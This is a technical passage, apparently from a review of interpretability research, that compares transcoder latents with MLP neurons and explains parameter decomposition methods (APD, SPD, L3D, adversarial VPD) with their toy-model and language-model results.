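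Larger models have more neurons for a dictionary of the same size to match, which explains some of the rise in the first column, but not all of it. The 27B model has 21,504 neurons per layer, or 43,008 after splitting by sign, and about 97,000 latents match them, so many neurons must have several copies. The rise in the second column is less certain. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, the shares are 48% for the smallest model, 53% for the 4B, 43% for the 12B and 55% for the 27B.

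For 11 of the 13 transcoders, matched latents accounted for a larger share of activations in the second half of the model than in the first. For seven, their share in the second half exceeded 50%. In Gemma 3 4B, the share rose from near zero in the earliest layers to more than half from the middle onwards. In attribution graphs, matched latents made up around 40% or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers and at most about a third of those in the first third.

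A wider dictionary matches more neurons, up to a point. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the proportion of neurons whose write direction matched at least one latent rose from 78% with 32,000 latents to 93% with 256,000, and stayed there at a million. The number of matched latents also levels off, so their share of the dictionary falls from about a quarter to about 1% as the dictionary grows.

### Do the unmatched latents describe anything in the MLP?

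Most latents don't match any single neuron, but they could still describe real computations that many neurons carry out together. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in three ways.

They first compared slopes, as Olah had suggested, by splitting the transcoder's Jacobian into the parts contributed by matched and unmatched latents. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The matched latents alone did equally well, and the unmatched ones reached only about 0.05. This test somewhat favours matched latents, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum of rank-one pieces, one per neuron. But an unmatched latent that summarised many neurons should also have improved the fit, and as a group these latents barely did. The result covers only small changes to the input and doesn't show what switching a latent off would do.

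The second test was whether latents recur when training starts from different random numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for the same layer, each with 64 active latents per token. They counted a latent as recurring if its read and write similarities to some latent in the other transcoder were both above 0.7.

| Latents in the dictionary | Recurring | Matched to a neuron | Both | Matched share of activations |
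|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 25.0% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 20.2% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 16.3% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 19.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 12.8% |

Nearly every matched latent recurs. Increasing the dictionary to a million latents adds few recurring ones, and the total number of recurring latents stays close to the 20,480 signed neurons in the layer. If the network had hundreds of thousands of distinct features that a wide enough transcoder could find, we would expect more latents to recur.

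But this pattern depends on the training recipe. With JumpReLU, a transcoder with 262,000 latents had about 67,000 recurring latents and only 13,000 matched ones, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report these latents but don't explain them. These latents are a serious exception to the paper's claim that only matched latents correspond stably to something in the MLP. The shares in the last column of the table are also far below those in the Gemma transcoders, so the finding that neurons account for half of all activations depends on the recipe too.

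The third test measured how far training had moved each latent from its random starting direction. In a transcoder with 64 active latents per token, the read directions of matched latents ended up almost perpendicular to their starting directions. Unmatched latents had a median similarity of 0.48 with theirs, so part of what a researcher reads from them may be left over from initialisation. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most latents still in use had rotated a long way, including unmatched ones.

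Shabalin and Piotrowski also initialized some transcoders with the neurons' read directions instead of random ones. This raised the fraction of latents with a read similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. In a comparison with 32 active latents, the transcoder initialized from neurons had slightly higher reconstruction error (20.9% against 19.5%) but affected the model's predictions slightly less. Evidently, two dictionaries can fit the same layer about equally well even when one resembles its neurons far more closely, so we can't tell from good reconstruction which is the better description.

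### Reconstructing the output and preserving the prediction

If matched latents account for much of what a transcoder computes, perhaps the neurons could compute it without a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the $k$ most active neurons for each token. This worked badly without correction, and in Gemma 3 4B the error was larger than the variance of the output. They then multiplied the pruned output by one trained matrix per layer. Each neuron still has one read direction and one write direction, but the write direction is no longer exactly the original network's.

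The corrected neurons changed the model's next-token probabilities less than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Adding a skip matrix from the layer's input reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the KL divergence.

The two measures can disagree because reconstruction error weights every direction in the output equally, while the prediction depends only on the directions that later layers use. Suppose an MLP writes $(10, 1)$ and the later layers read only the second number. An approximation of $(9.9, 0)$ has a squared error of 1.01 but loses the number they read, while $(7, 1)$ has a squared error of 9 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Training a transcoder to minimise squared error would favour $(9.9, 0)$. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but has little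 to do with the model's behaviour.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, which the standard transcoder loss doesn't include. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from that extra objective.

### What transcoders find that neurons don't

Transcoders do much better than neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected each one. The text that activated the chosen unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. The neurons could still separate texts with and without a phrase quite well, but they were evidently responding to something else that tends to accompany it.

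The size of the advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder scored 2.6%, while one trained with a nested objective, which makes smaller sections of the dictionary work on their own, scored 21.7%. On 113 broader classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or programming languages, the best single neuron did at least as well as the best single latent in all eight models tested. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original models represent the phrases as units.

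Neurons are also less consistent than latents outside their strongest activations. In one test, a language model received ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and had to match a further excerpt to the right unit. Neurons scored about as well as latents when all the excerpts came from the top of the activation range, but their scores fell noticeably more than those of latents when the excerpts came from the whole range.

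A transcoder latent can correspond approximately to a combination of neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder had latents that responded strongly only to "red", and their write directions were approximately combinations of a few neurons. A combination of four neurons reproduced one of these directions with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. A different transcoder for the same layer found only latents that matched the original three neurons.

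Partly matched latents may matter more than their similarity suggests. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing these lowers accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same directions, 63 of them strongly matched to the neurons. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them an artefact of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The 24 latents seem to make up for much of the signal lost when the 63 are removed, which is hard to explain if they are irrelevant.

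In two open CLTs, latents that write mostly to later layers tended to match neurons less well. This fits the argument about skipped steps, but a latent that correctly combined the work of several layers might also not resemble any single neuron.

### Circuits traced on neurons

Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly on neurons, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B but also in two Gemma 2 models. They used the subject–verb agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits* and made two changes that made the neuron circuits much smaller.

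Arora and colleagues used true MLP neurons instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the repeated gradient estimates with RelP, which needs a single backward pass through a linearised copy of the model. RelP fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scales, as attribution graphs do, and also fixes the gate nonlinearities. It halves the gradient wherever the gated MLP multiplies two readings, because input-times-gradient would otherwise count each product twice. For example, $x \times x$ at $x = 3$ is 9, but the slope is 6, so input-times-gradient gives $3 \times 6 = 18$.

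With both changes, about 200 neurons accounted for most of the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Setting every other neuron to its average value left the preference nearly intact, and setting those 200 to their averages nearly removed it. The circuits were about as small as those built from SAE latents, though this doesn't show that neuron circuits are as small as transcoder circuits. The connections were far less sparse than the neurons, since keeping 80% of the effect took roughly 100,000 of them.

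The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", that matched the groups earlier work had found with a CLT in a different model. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other state capitals, and changing five of the six groups altered the top answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

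This is good evidence that individual neurons can have roles a person would recognise. It is less informative about the whole circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 by hand and left the other 234 unexplained. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Are neurons the wrong unit?

The usual case against neurons is that single neurons respond to unrelated things, and that circuits made of neurons are therefore too large to be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results support the first claim for moderate activations and probably for early layers, but much less for strong activations in later layers. Arora and colleagues' results contradict the second claim on the tasks they studied. Earlier work often compared learned latents with a weak version of the neuron basis, and this weak baseline accounts for some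 of the apparent benefit of learning new units.

Tests by Ye and colleagues support the same conclusion. On SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs, classifiers reading a few neurons in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were 82.7% accurate, compared with 84.6% for an SAE and 85.4% for a transcoder. But a model with random weights reached 79.8%, so we can't conclude from this test that any of the units are the right ones.

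Transcoders can still give shorter explanations. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders for Gemma had higher replacement scores than neurons, though transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents did not. Transcoders are also well suited to finding sparse neurons when a layer consists of them. In the *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a network built so that the true neurons are known, a transcoder's write directions matched the true neurons better than an SAE's did.

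Neurons are a stronger alternative to transcoder latents in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons per layer. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half as many as a typical transcoder has latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on such a layer, and its latents matched only 25.6% of the layer's neurons. They advise against using transcoders on these models, at least at current widths.

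## How can a network's weights be split into mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition allows its parts less freedom than a transcoder has, because they must add up to the network's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They write all the weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and look for vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that sum to it:

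$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

A component can have non-zero entries in any layer, so it can describe a computation spread over many neurons and several matrices. Braun and colleagues call the components mechanisms if they are faithful, minimal and simple. Components are faithful if they sum to the original weights, and minimal if as few as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. They are simple if each involves as little computation as possible.

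All three conditions are needed to rule out useless decompositions. The whole network, treated as one component, is faithful and minimal but not simple. A list of single neurons is faithful and fairly simple, but not minimal, because one input may need thousands of them. Without faithfulness, the components could be unrelated networks that happen to give the right outputs.

The triangle of three features in two dimensions illustrates the conditions. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$, which compresses three features into two numbers and then recovers the features. If only feature 1 is present, the output is $(1, 0, 0)$. Setting the second and third columns to zero doesn't change this, because it affects only the two outputs that the ReLU sets to zero anyway. This input therefore needs only one of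 the three components when we split $W$ by columns. If we split $W$ by rows instead, an input with only feature 2 needs both rows, because dropping either one gives a wrong output. Both splits are faithful, but the split by columns is more minimal.

The approach assumes that mechanisms add together in the weights, an assumption Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. It holds approximately in their toy models and in current theories of how networks could compute in superposition, but only experiments can show whether it holds in large trained networks.

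### The shortest description of the computation

The conditions come from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description of the data is the one that takes the fewest bits. Here the description must include which components the network used on each input and how strongly it used them.

Suppose there are 1,024 rank-one components and recording the strength of each takes 8 bits. Recording all of them takes 8,192 bits per input. If only five matter for a given input, we can list just those five, using 10 bits to name each one and 8 bits for its strength, for a total of 90 bits.

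The same arithmetic determines when two rank-one pieces should count as one component. If an input uses both, listing them separately takes 36 bits, while listing them as one component with two strengths takes 26, since the pair needs only one name. But if an input uses only one of the two, the separate listing takes 18 bits and the merged one still takes 26. Merging therefore saves bits if the pieces occur together on more than four ninths of the inputs that use either. In general, with $\alpha$ bits per strength, the cost for an input is

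$$\log_2(C)\times(\text{number of active components}) \;+\; \alpha\times(\text{total rank of the active components})$$

The first term rewards minimality and the second rewards simplicity. Braun and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting that controls how finely the method divides the network. When $\alpha$ is zero, the method does not penalize rank, so the best description is the whole network as one component. As $\alpha$ grows, every component becomes rank one. The principle therefore specifies the tradeoff between minimality and simplicity, but a researcher still has to choose the level of detail.

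### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Gradient descent can't minimise the number of active components or their ranks directly, for the same reason that it can't minimise L0. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) approximates both. Each training step begins by running the original network on an input and estimating how much each component matters:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

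The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_o(x)$ gives the change in output $o$ for a small change in each weight. Its dot product with $P_c$ estimates the effect of removing the whole component, and the formula averages this estimate over all $d$ outputs. APD then keeps the components with the largest attributions, adds them up to form a smaller set of weights $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network again with those weights alone. Training adjusts the components to reduce

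$$\Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\big(f(x|\theta^*),\, f(x|\kappa(x))\big) + \alpha \sum_{c\ \mathrm{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first term measures faithfulness. The second measures the difference $D$ between the original output and the output from the active components. The third raises each singular value $\lambda$ of the active components' matrices to a power $p$ of at most 1 and adds up the results, as a proxy for rank. In some experiments the researchers also matched hidden activations, because the selected components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

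APD selects the top components across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others. But the researcher has to choose the average number per input in advance, and this requirement caused much of the trouble in the experiments.

### What the first method recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they could predict the right components. The simplest was the toy model of superposition, which stores five features in two dimensions. The expected components are the columns of its weight matrix, as in the triangle example. APD found all five, while SVD could return only two. The learned columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones but were 0.893 times as long. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the length ratio 0.935. The researchers suspect that the columns shrink because the penalty on singular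 values conflicts with the need to match the output.

A harder test used a network with 100 inputs, each non-zero 1% of the time, and one MLP layer of 50 neurons. The network learns to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for every input, so it seems to compute more functions than it has neurons, and several neurons contribute to each function. Starting with 130 components, APD found one for each of the 100 functions, and each component used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that function. The error rose only slightly when the researchers switched off a random half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, and rose far more when they switched those off as well.

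Some components also performed part of a second function, partly because of how many components were allowed to be active. On average, one of the 100 inputs is non-zero in each example. When the researchers allowed 1.28 active components per example, training used the extra capacity to spread some functions over several components. When they allowed exactly one, some batches had more active inputs than allowed components, which led training to combine two functions in one component.

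The third test divided the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for single functions, now with weights in both layers, although more components than before combined two functions. This is good evidence that the approach can work across layers.

APD did worst on a hand-coded network in which four control inputs each switch on a different wave-shaped function. The best of many runs mostly separated the four functions but assigned some weights to the wrong component. Small changes to the settings produced very different results.

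The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Each component is as large as the whole network, so splitting a network of a million weights into 1,000 components means training a billion numbers. In the worst case, where the number of components grows with the number of weights, the computation grows with the square of the network's size. The attributions also need one backward pass per output, which is manageable for 100 outputs but not for a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

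The attributions can also be badly wrong. Suppose a unit's output can't exceed 1 and a component contributes 3 to its input. A slightly smaller contribution would leave the output at 1, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. But removing the component would lower the output to 0. APD would then leave out a component that the network needs and train others to replace it.

### Parts that cancel

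Errors in the attributions matter more because the selection step tests only one combination of components, in which all the unselected ones are removed together. Suppose that on some input the rest of the network contributes 5 to an output, component A adds 3 and component B subtracts 3. The output is 5, and it stays 5 if we remove A and B together. But removing only A gives 2, and removing only B gives 8. Removing both at once would therefore make them look unused, although both affect the output. In their 2026 work on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important in such a case.

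*Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives a more extreme example with 100 components. The first 99 are separate networks, each trained from scratch on one of the original network's tasks. The hundredth is whatever must be added to make the total equal $\theta^*$. This set is perfectly faithful, and it is also minimal because a single component gives the right output on each task. Yet the 99 networks may have nothing to do with how the original works. The decomposition fails when we remove only some of the unneeded components, because the hundredth no longer cancels those that remain.

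Braun and colleagues therefore also required that unused components could be removed partially and in any combination. They couldn't test every combination during training, so they used attributions to approximate this requirement.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the attributions with actual removals. They also made the parts much smaller. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

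$$W^l \approx \sum_{c} u_c^l \,(v_c^l)^\top$$

A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for a full copy of the matrix. A mechanism that has a rank above one or spans several layers has to be assembled afterwards from subcomponents that are needed on the same inputs.

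Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on each input $x$, which determines how much of it should be removable without changing the output. Any amount can be removed if $g_c(x)$ is 0, up to 5% if it is 0.95, and none if it is 1. Measuring $g_c(x)$ directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict it from $v_c \cdot a$, the amount of the activation vector $a$ that the subcomponent reads.

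Training then multiplies every subcomponent by a random mask between its importance and 1:

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1)$$

The masked subcomponents form a new set of weights, and training penalises any difference between the output with these weights and the original output.

The cancelling parts show why random masks help. If A and B both had an importance of 0, their masks might be 0.2 and 0.9 on one step. The output would be $5 + 0.6 - 2.7 = 2.9$ instead of 5. Over many steps, the average squared error would be 1.5. Training can reduce this error by raising the importance of both parts, or by changing the split so they no longer cancel.

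The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{faithfulness}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{all\ layers}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{one\ layer}} + \beta_3\sum_{l,c}|g_c^l(x)|^p$$

The second term masks every matrix at once. The third masks one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. Without the last term, giving every subcomponent an importance of 1 would be a perfect solution, and no mask would remove anything.

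This penalty applies to importances, not the size of the weights, so it doesn't shrink the subcomponents. Splitting a necessary subcomponent into two copies of half the size doubles the penalty, because both halves are still necessary and each has an importance of about 1.

A complicated importance predictor raises fewer concerns than a complicated SAE encoder. The encoder might detect a property that the network never uses, whereas if SPD's predictor wrongly marks a component as unimportant, removing that component changes the output. But random sampling tests only a small fraction of the possible masks, so the 2026 method also searches for the most damaging ones.

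Even a rank-one subcomponent can hold two mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs. If both mechanisms write in the same direction, their sum $uv_1^\top + uv_2^\top$ equals $u(v_1+v_2)^\top$, which is still rank one. The importance penalty is the same as if they were separate. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some later decompositions and added a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often.

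### Comparing the two methods on toy models

The table compares the learned columns with the true columns in the superposition models. A perfect score is 1 on both measures. The last two models have an identity matrix between the compression and recovery steps.

| Toy model | Cosine similarity, APD | Length ratio, APD | Cosine similarity, SPD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
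| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

SPD almost eliminated the shrinkage and gave the same result on the basic superposition models from different random starting values. The identity matrix tests whether the method splits a computation needlessly, as a transcoder does with a layer that only copies its input. SPD had 20 subcomponents for the two-dimensional identity matrix and used only two. Since almost every input needs both, they count as a single component of rank two. SPD can't determine which two directions are right, because any pair of subcomponents that sums to the identity works equally well.

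The two methods gave different results for the MLP's output matrix in the network with 100 functions. Both split the input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. APD split the output matrix into about 100 parts too, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were active together on nearly every input. They amount to one component that copies all the neurons' results back to the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD's result came from a poor choice for the number of active components. SPD's parts do match the original weights more closely, and they don't partly perform a second function.

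But SPD's decomposition also depends on the importance penalty. When the researchers set it too high, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per function, much as it had with APD. They could tell something was wrong because the importances fell well below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. Researchers could look for the same signs in an unfamiliar network, although the signs might be less clear.

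SPD also worked on the two-layer network and on a new one with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers. APD had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers. SPD's results for these deeper networks varied with the random starting values, and the researchers grouped subcomponents from different layers using what they already knew about the functions, knowledge they would not have for a language model.

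SPD's design has two other limits. It predicts each subcomponent's importance only from what that subcomponent reads, which isn't always enough to determine whether later layers will use the result. Its importance penalty also counts subcomponents in separate matrices separately, which favours mechanisms confined to one layer.

### Are the toy models' answers really known?

The disagreement over the output matrix shows that researchers were less sure of the answers to these tests than the phrase "ground truth" suggests. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were initially unsure whether to expect one component in that matrix or 100.

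There is a deeper problem with this network. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, examined how it achieves a lower error than a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. The cause lies in the fixed random matrix $W_E$ that places the 100 inputs in the residual stream. Its directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the others. Training the network is therefore equivalent to training an ordinary MLP to produce

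$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where $M$ is a matrix that mixes the inputs and describes the correction for the leak. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with the leak and continued training without it, the advantage disappeared at once. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that matter most to $M$. The network's advantage therefore seems to come from correcting the leak rather than from fitting 100 ReLU functions into 50 neurons.

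This weakens the claim that the methods recovered a known set of 100 mechanisms, because those 100 functions describe the task the researchers set, and the network may perform it differently. The decompositions may still be correct, since a network that corrects a leak still has weights to explain. The multi-layer networks use the same task and the same kind of random matrix, so the doubt probably extends to them. The plain superposition models aren't affected and remain the clearest successes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers motivate parameter decomposition partly by the need to separate real connections from interference, but haven't tested whether it does this on a network in which the interference is known.

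### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) splits gradients instead of requiring that the parts sum to the weights. Its method, L3D, measures the divergence $D$ between the network's output on one input and its output on a second, randomly chosen input, which serves as a reference. It then computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to every weight. This gradient shows which small changes to the weights would move the first output towards the reference or away from it.

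L3D then learns a set of low-rank directions in the space of weights, a few of which should be enough to reconstruct the gradient for any pair:

$$\nabla_W D \;\approx\; V^{out}\,\Lambda\,V^{in}\,\nabla_W D$$

$V^{in}$ measures how strongly the gradient involves each direction, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest values, and $V^{out}$ converts them back into changes to the weights. If an input doesn't use the computation a direction belongs to, moving the weights slightly along that direction shouldn't affect the output for that input, so the direction's value should be near zero.

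*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that L3D reconstructs gradients rather than weights. Its directions needn't add up to the network's weights, and their signs are arbitrary. They show which way to change the weights to affect a computation, but not how much of the existing weights that computation accounts for. SPD can remove a part completely and check the result, whereas L3D's training depends only on gradients at the network's current weights.

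The directions were still informative on toy models. In a model with five features in two dimensions, they were almost parallel to the true ones, although the reconstruction error for the gradients was 19%. Chrisman and colleagues also trained a network with ten inputs and five hidden units to compute fixed mixtures of its inputs, so the same weights had to be used in several computations. L3D found one direction per input with an error of 6.4%, and the mixing coefficients calculated from these directions correlated closely with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$).

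A deeper network that squares each of five inputs was harder to split, with an error of 32%. Part of the error came from the settings, which allowed only half a direction per input on average. Moving the weights along one direction, even fairly far, mainly changed the matching output, so the slopes were more reliable here than one might expect.

The trials on real models were brief. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. One direction mostly affects the word after "Once upon", and another the word after "Thank". The reconstruction error was 40%. The error was lower, at 23%, on a block of a small image-recognition network, but many of the directions were harder to interpret and 40% were never active.

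## What does adversarial testing add, and how well does the split reproduce a language model?

SPD tests a split by removing random amounts of the parts that an input shouldn't need. This worked on toy models. On language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the same training produced splits that did much worse when the removals were chosen to do damage than when they were random. Their 2026 method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition, therefore adds a search for damaging removals to the training. They abbreviate it VPD because their first method was already called APD.

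Random masks can miss a serious fault. Suppose ten subcomponents each carry a tenth of some signal, the network works almost normally as long as a fifth of the signal arrives, and the importance predictor wrongly gives all ten an importance of 0. Each mask is then a random number between 0 and 1, and the ten add up to less than 2 only about once in 3,600 draws, so training would rarely encounter the failure. But a researcher who trusted the importances would leave all ten subcomponents out of the explanation and lose the signal. A search that repeatedly adjusts the masks in whichever direction increases the error can find this fault quickly, if the output gets slightly worse before it fails.

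Bushnaq and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained two decompositions that differed only in whether training included the search. The search helped most where the masks removed every unneeded part almost completely.

### The five terms of the loss

VPD keeps SPD's subcomponents, importances $g$ and masks, and a number $r$ between 0 and 1 again sets each mask. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, $W$ is the original weights and $W'(r)$ is the masked weights. $N$ is the number of token positions in a batch, and $P$ is the number of weights in the decomposed matrices. The sum $s_c = \sum_t |g_{t,c}|^p$ adds up the importance of subcomponent $c$ over the token positions in the batch.

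| Term | Formula | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | $\max_r D\big(f(x;W),\, f(x;W'(r))\big)$ | Keep the output the same under the worst masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | $D\big(f(x;W),\, f(x;W'(r))\big)$, random $r$ | Keep it the same under typical masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c$ | Use few subcomponents per token | 0.0002 |
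| Frequency minimality | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$ | Separate mechanisms that share a subcomponent | 0.0001 |
| Leftover size | $\frac{1}{P}\sum_{l,i,j} (\Delta^l_{ij})^2$ | Make the subcomponents sum to the original weights | 10,000,000 |

$D$ is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the masked model's. It is zero when the two match and grows as the masked model gives less probability to the original's likely tokens.

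The last term concerns the leftover part, or Delta, which is whatever remains of a weight matrix after subtracting all its subcomponents:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top$$

Including Delta makes the sum exact by construction. But Delta can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation that no subcomponent describes. VPD therefore penalises Delta's size and fixes its importance at 0, which lets both the random and adversarial masks remove it.

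The exponent $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty when $p$ is 2, and about 0.40 when $p$ is 0.4. The early penalty is easier to optimise, while the late one is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use and pushes small importances to zero.

The frequency term, unlike the importance term, rewards splitting a subcomponent that holds two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues found some subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the input pointed strongly along the read direction and another when it pointed strongly against it. Before the division by $N$, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on 1,000 positions contributes $1000 \times \log_2 1001$, or about 9,970, while two subcomponents that cover 500 positions each contribute about 8,970 together. The researchers arrived at this formula mainly by trial and error, but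 they also offer an argument from description length. Errors in a subcomponent's weights do more harm if the network uses it often, so describing those weights adequately takes more digits.

VPD also replaces SPD's tiny importance predictors with a single transformer. It takes in the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every position in the text and predicts all the importances together. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. The subcomponents may be simple, but finding which ones matter on a given text requires this much larger network. The transformer also reads the text in both directions, so it can use later words that the language model hasn't reached.

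A smaller change corrects a mistake in SPD, a function that allowed slightly negative masks. Bushnaq and colleagues now think that function caused most of SPD's needless splitting under a high importance penalty.

### The search for damaging masks

The search is a form of gradient ascent. It calculates how each $r$ affects the error, moves every $r$ in the direction that increases the error, and resets any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. As with random masks, the importances limit how much of each subcomponent the search can remove. The masks can differ between tokens, so the masked model may use different weights at each position in a text.

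A thorough search at every training step would take too much computation, so training keeps the values of $r$ from one batch to the next and improves them three times per step. Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient but "not principled", because the search could get stuck at masks that no longer do much harm. To evaluate a finished decomposition, they start a new search on each batch, run it for longer, and use the same $r$ for a subcomponent on every text in the batch. The training loss still includes random masks because they keep training from stalling early on, and because a decomposition trained only against the worst masks might do poorly on ordinary ones.

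### Why a lookup table fails the test

A more extreme version of the earlier example of 99 unrelated networks and a remainder has a separate part for every training example. Each part alone gives the original output on its own example, and one last part again makes the sum equal the original weights. Reconstruction is perfect, but the parts are in effect a lookup table of the training data. Anyone could build all but the last part without looking inside the network, and the table would not help with new text.

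A network with a single weight of 2, which computes $2x$, illustrates the failure. If the training inputs are 1, 5 and 7, the table could consist of three parts of 2 and a last part of −4, which sum to 2. On the input 1, the first part alone gives the correct output of 2. Keeping the second part as well changes the output to 4, and keeping the last part instead of the second changes it to −2. The table marks both of these parts as unneeded on this input, so keeping either one should not change the output. Because it does, the split fails. Random masks would also catch a table this crude. Adversarial search is more useful for finding faults that appear only when many masks take unusual values together.

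Passing the test would also allow researchers to combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose parts 1 to 5 explain the output on one prompt and parts 4 to 9 explain it on another. Parts 6 to 9 are removable on the first prompt, so including them should leave its output unchanged, and the same holds for parts 1 to 3 on the second. Parts 1 to 9 should therefore reproduce both outputs. In general, if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of parts that two inputs need,

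$$f\Big(x_1;\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1;\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

and likewise for $x_2$. With the lookup table, combining the explanations of two inputs would give $4x$, which is wrong for both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to merge explanations of single prompts into accounts of narrow tasks, then of broader ones, and eventually of the whole model. They say it is unclear whether their present decomposition is robust enough for this.

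One prediction of the argument did hold up, which was that the number of active subcomponents would stay about the same when more were available. If the method were building a lookup table, it could use the extra subcomponents to build a bigger one. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main experiment. In every run, about 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens.

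### Splitting a four-layer language model

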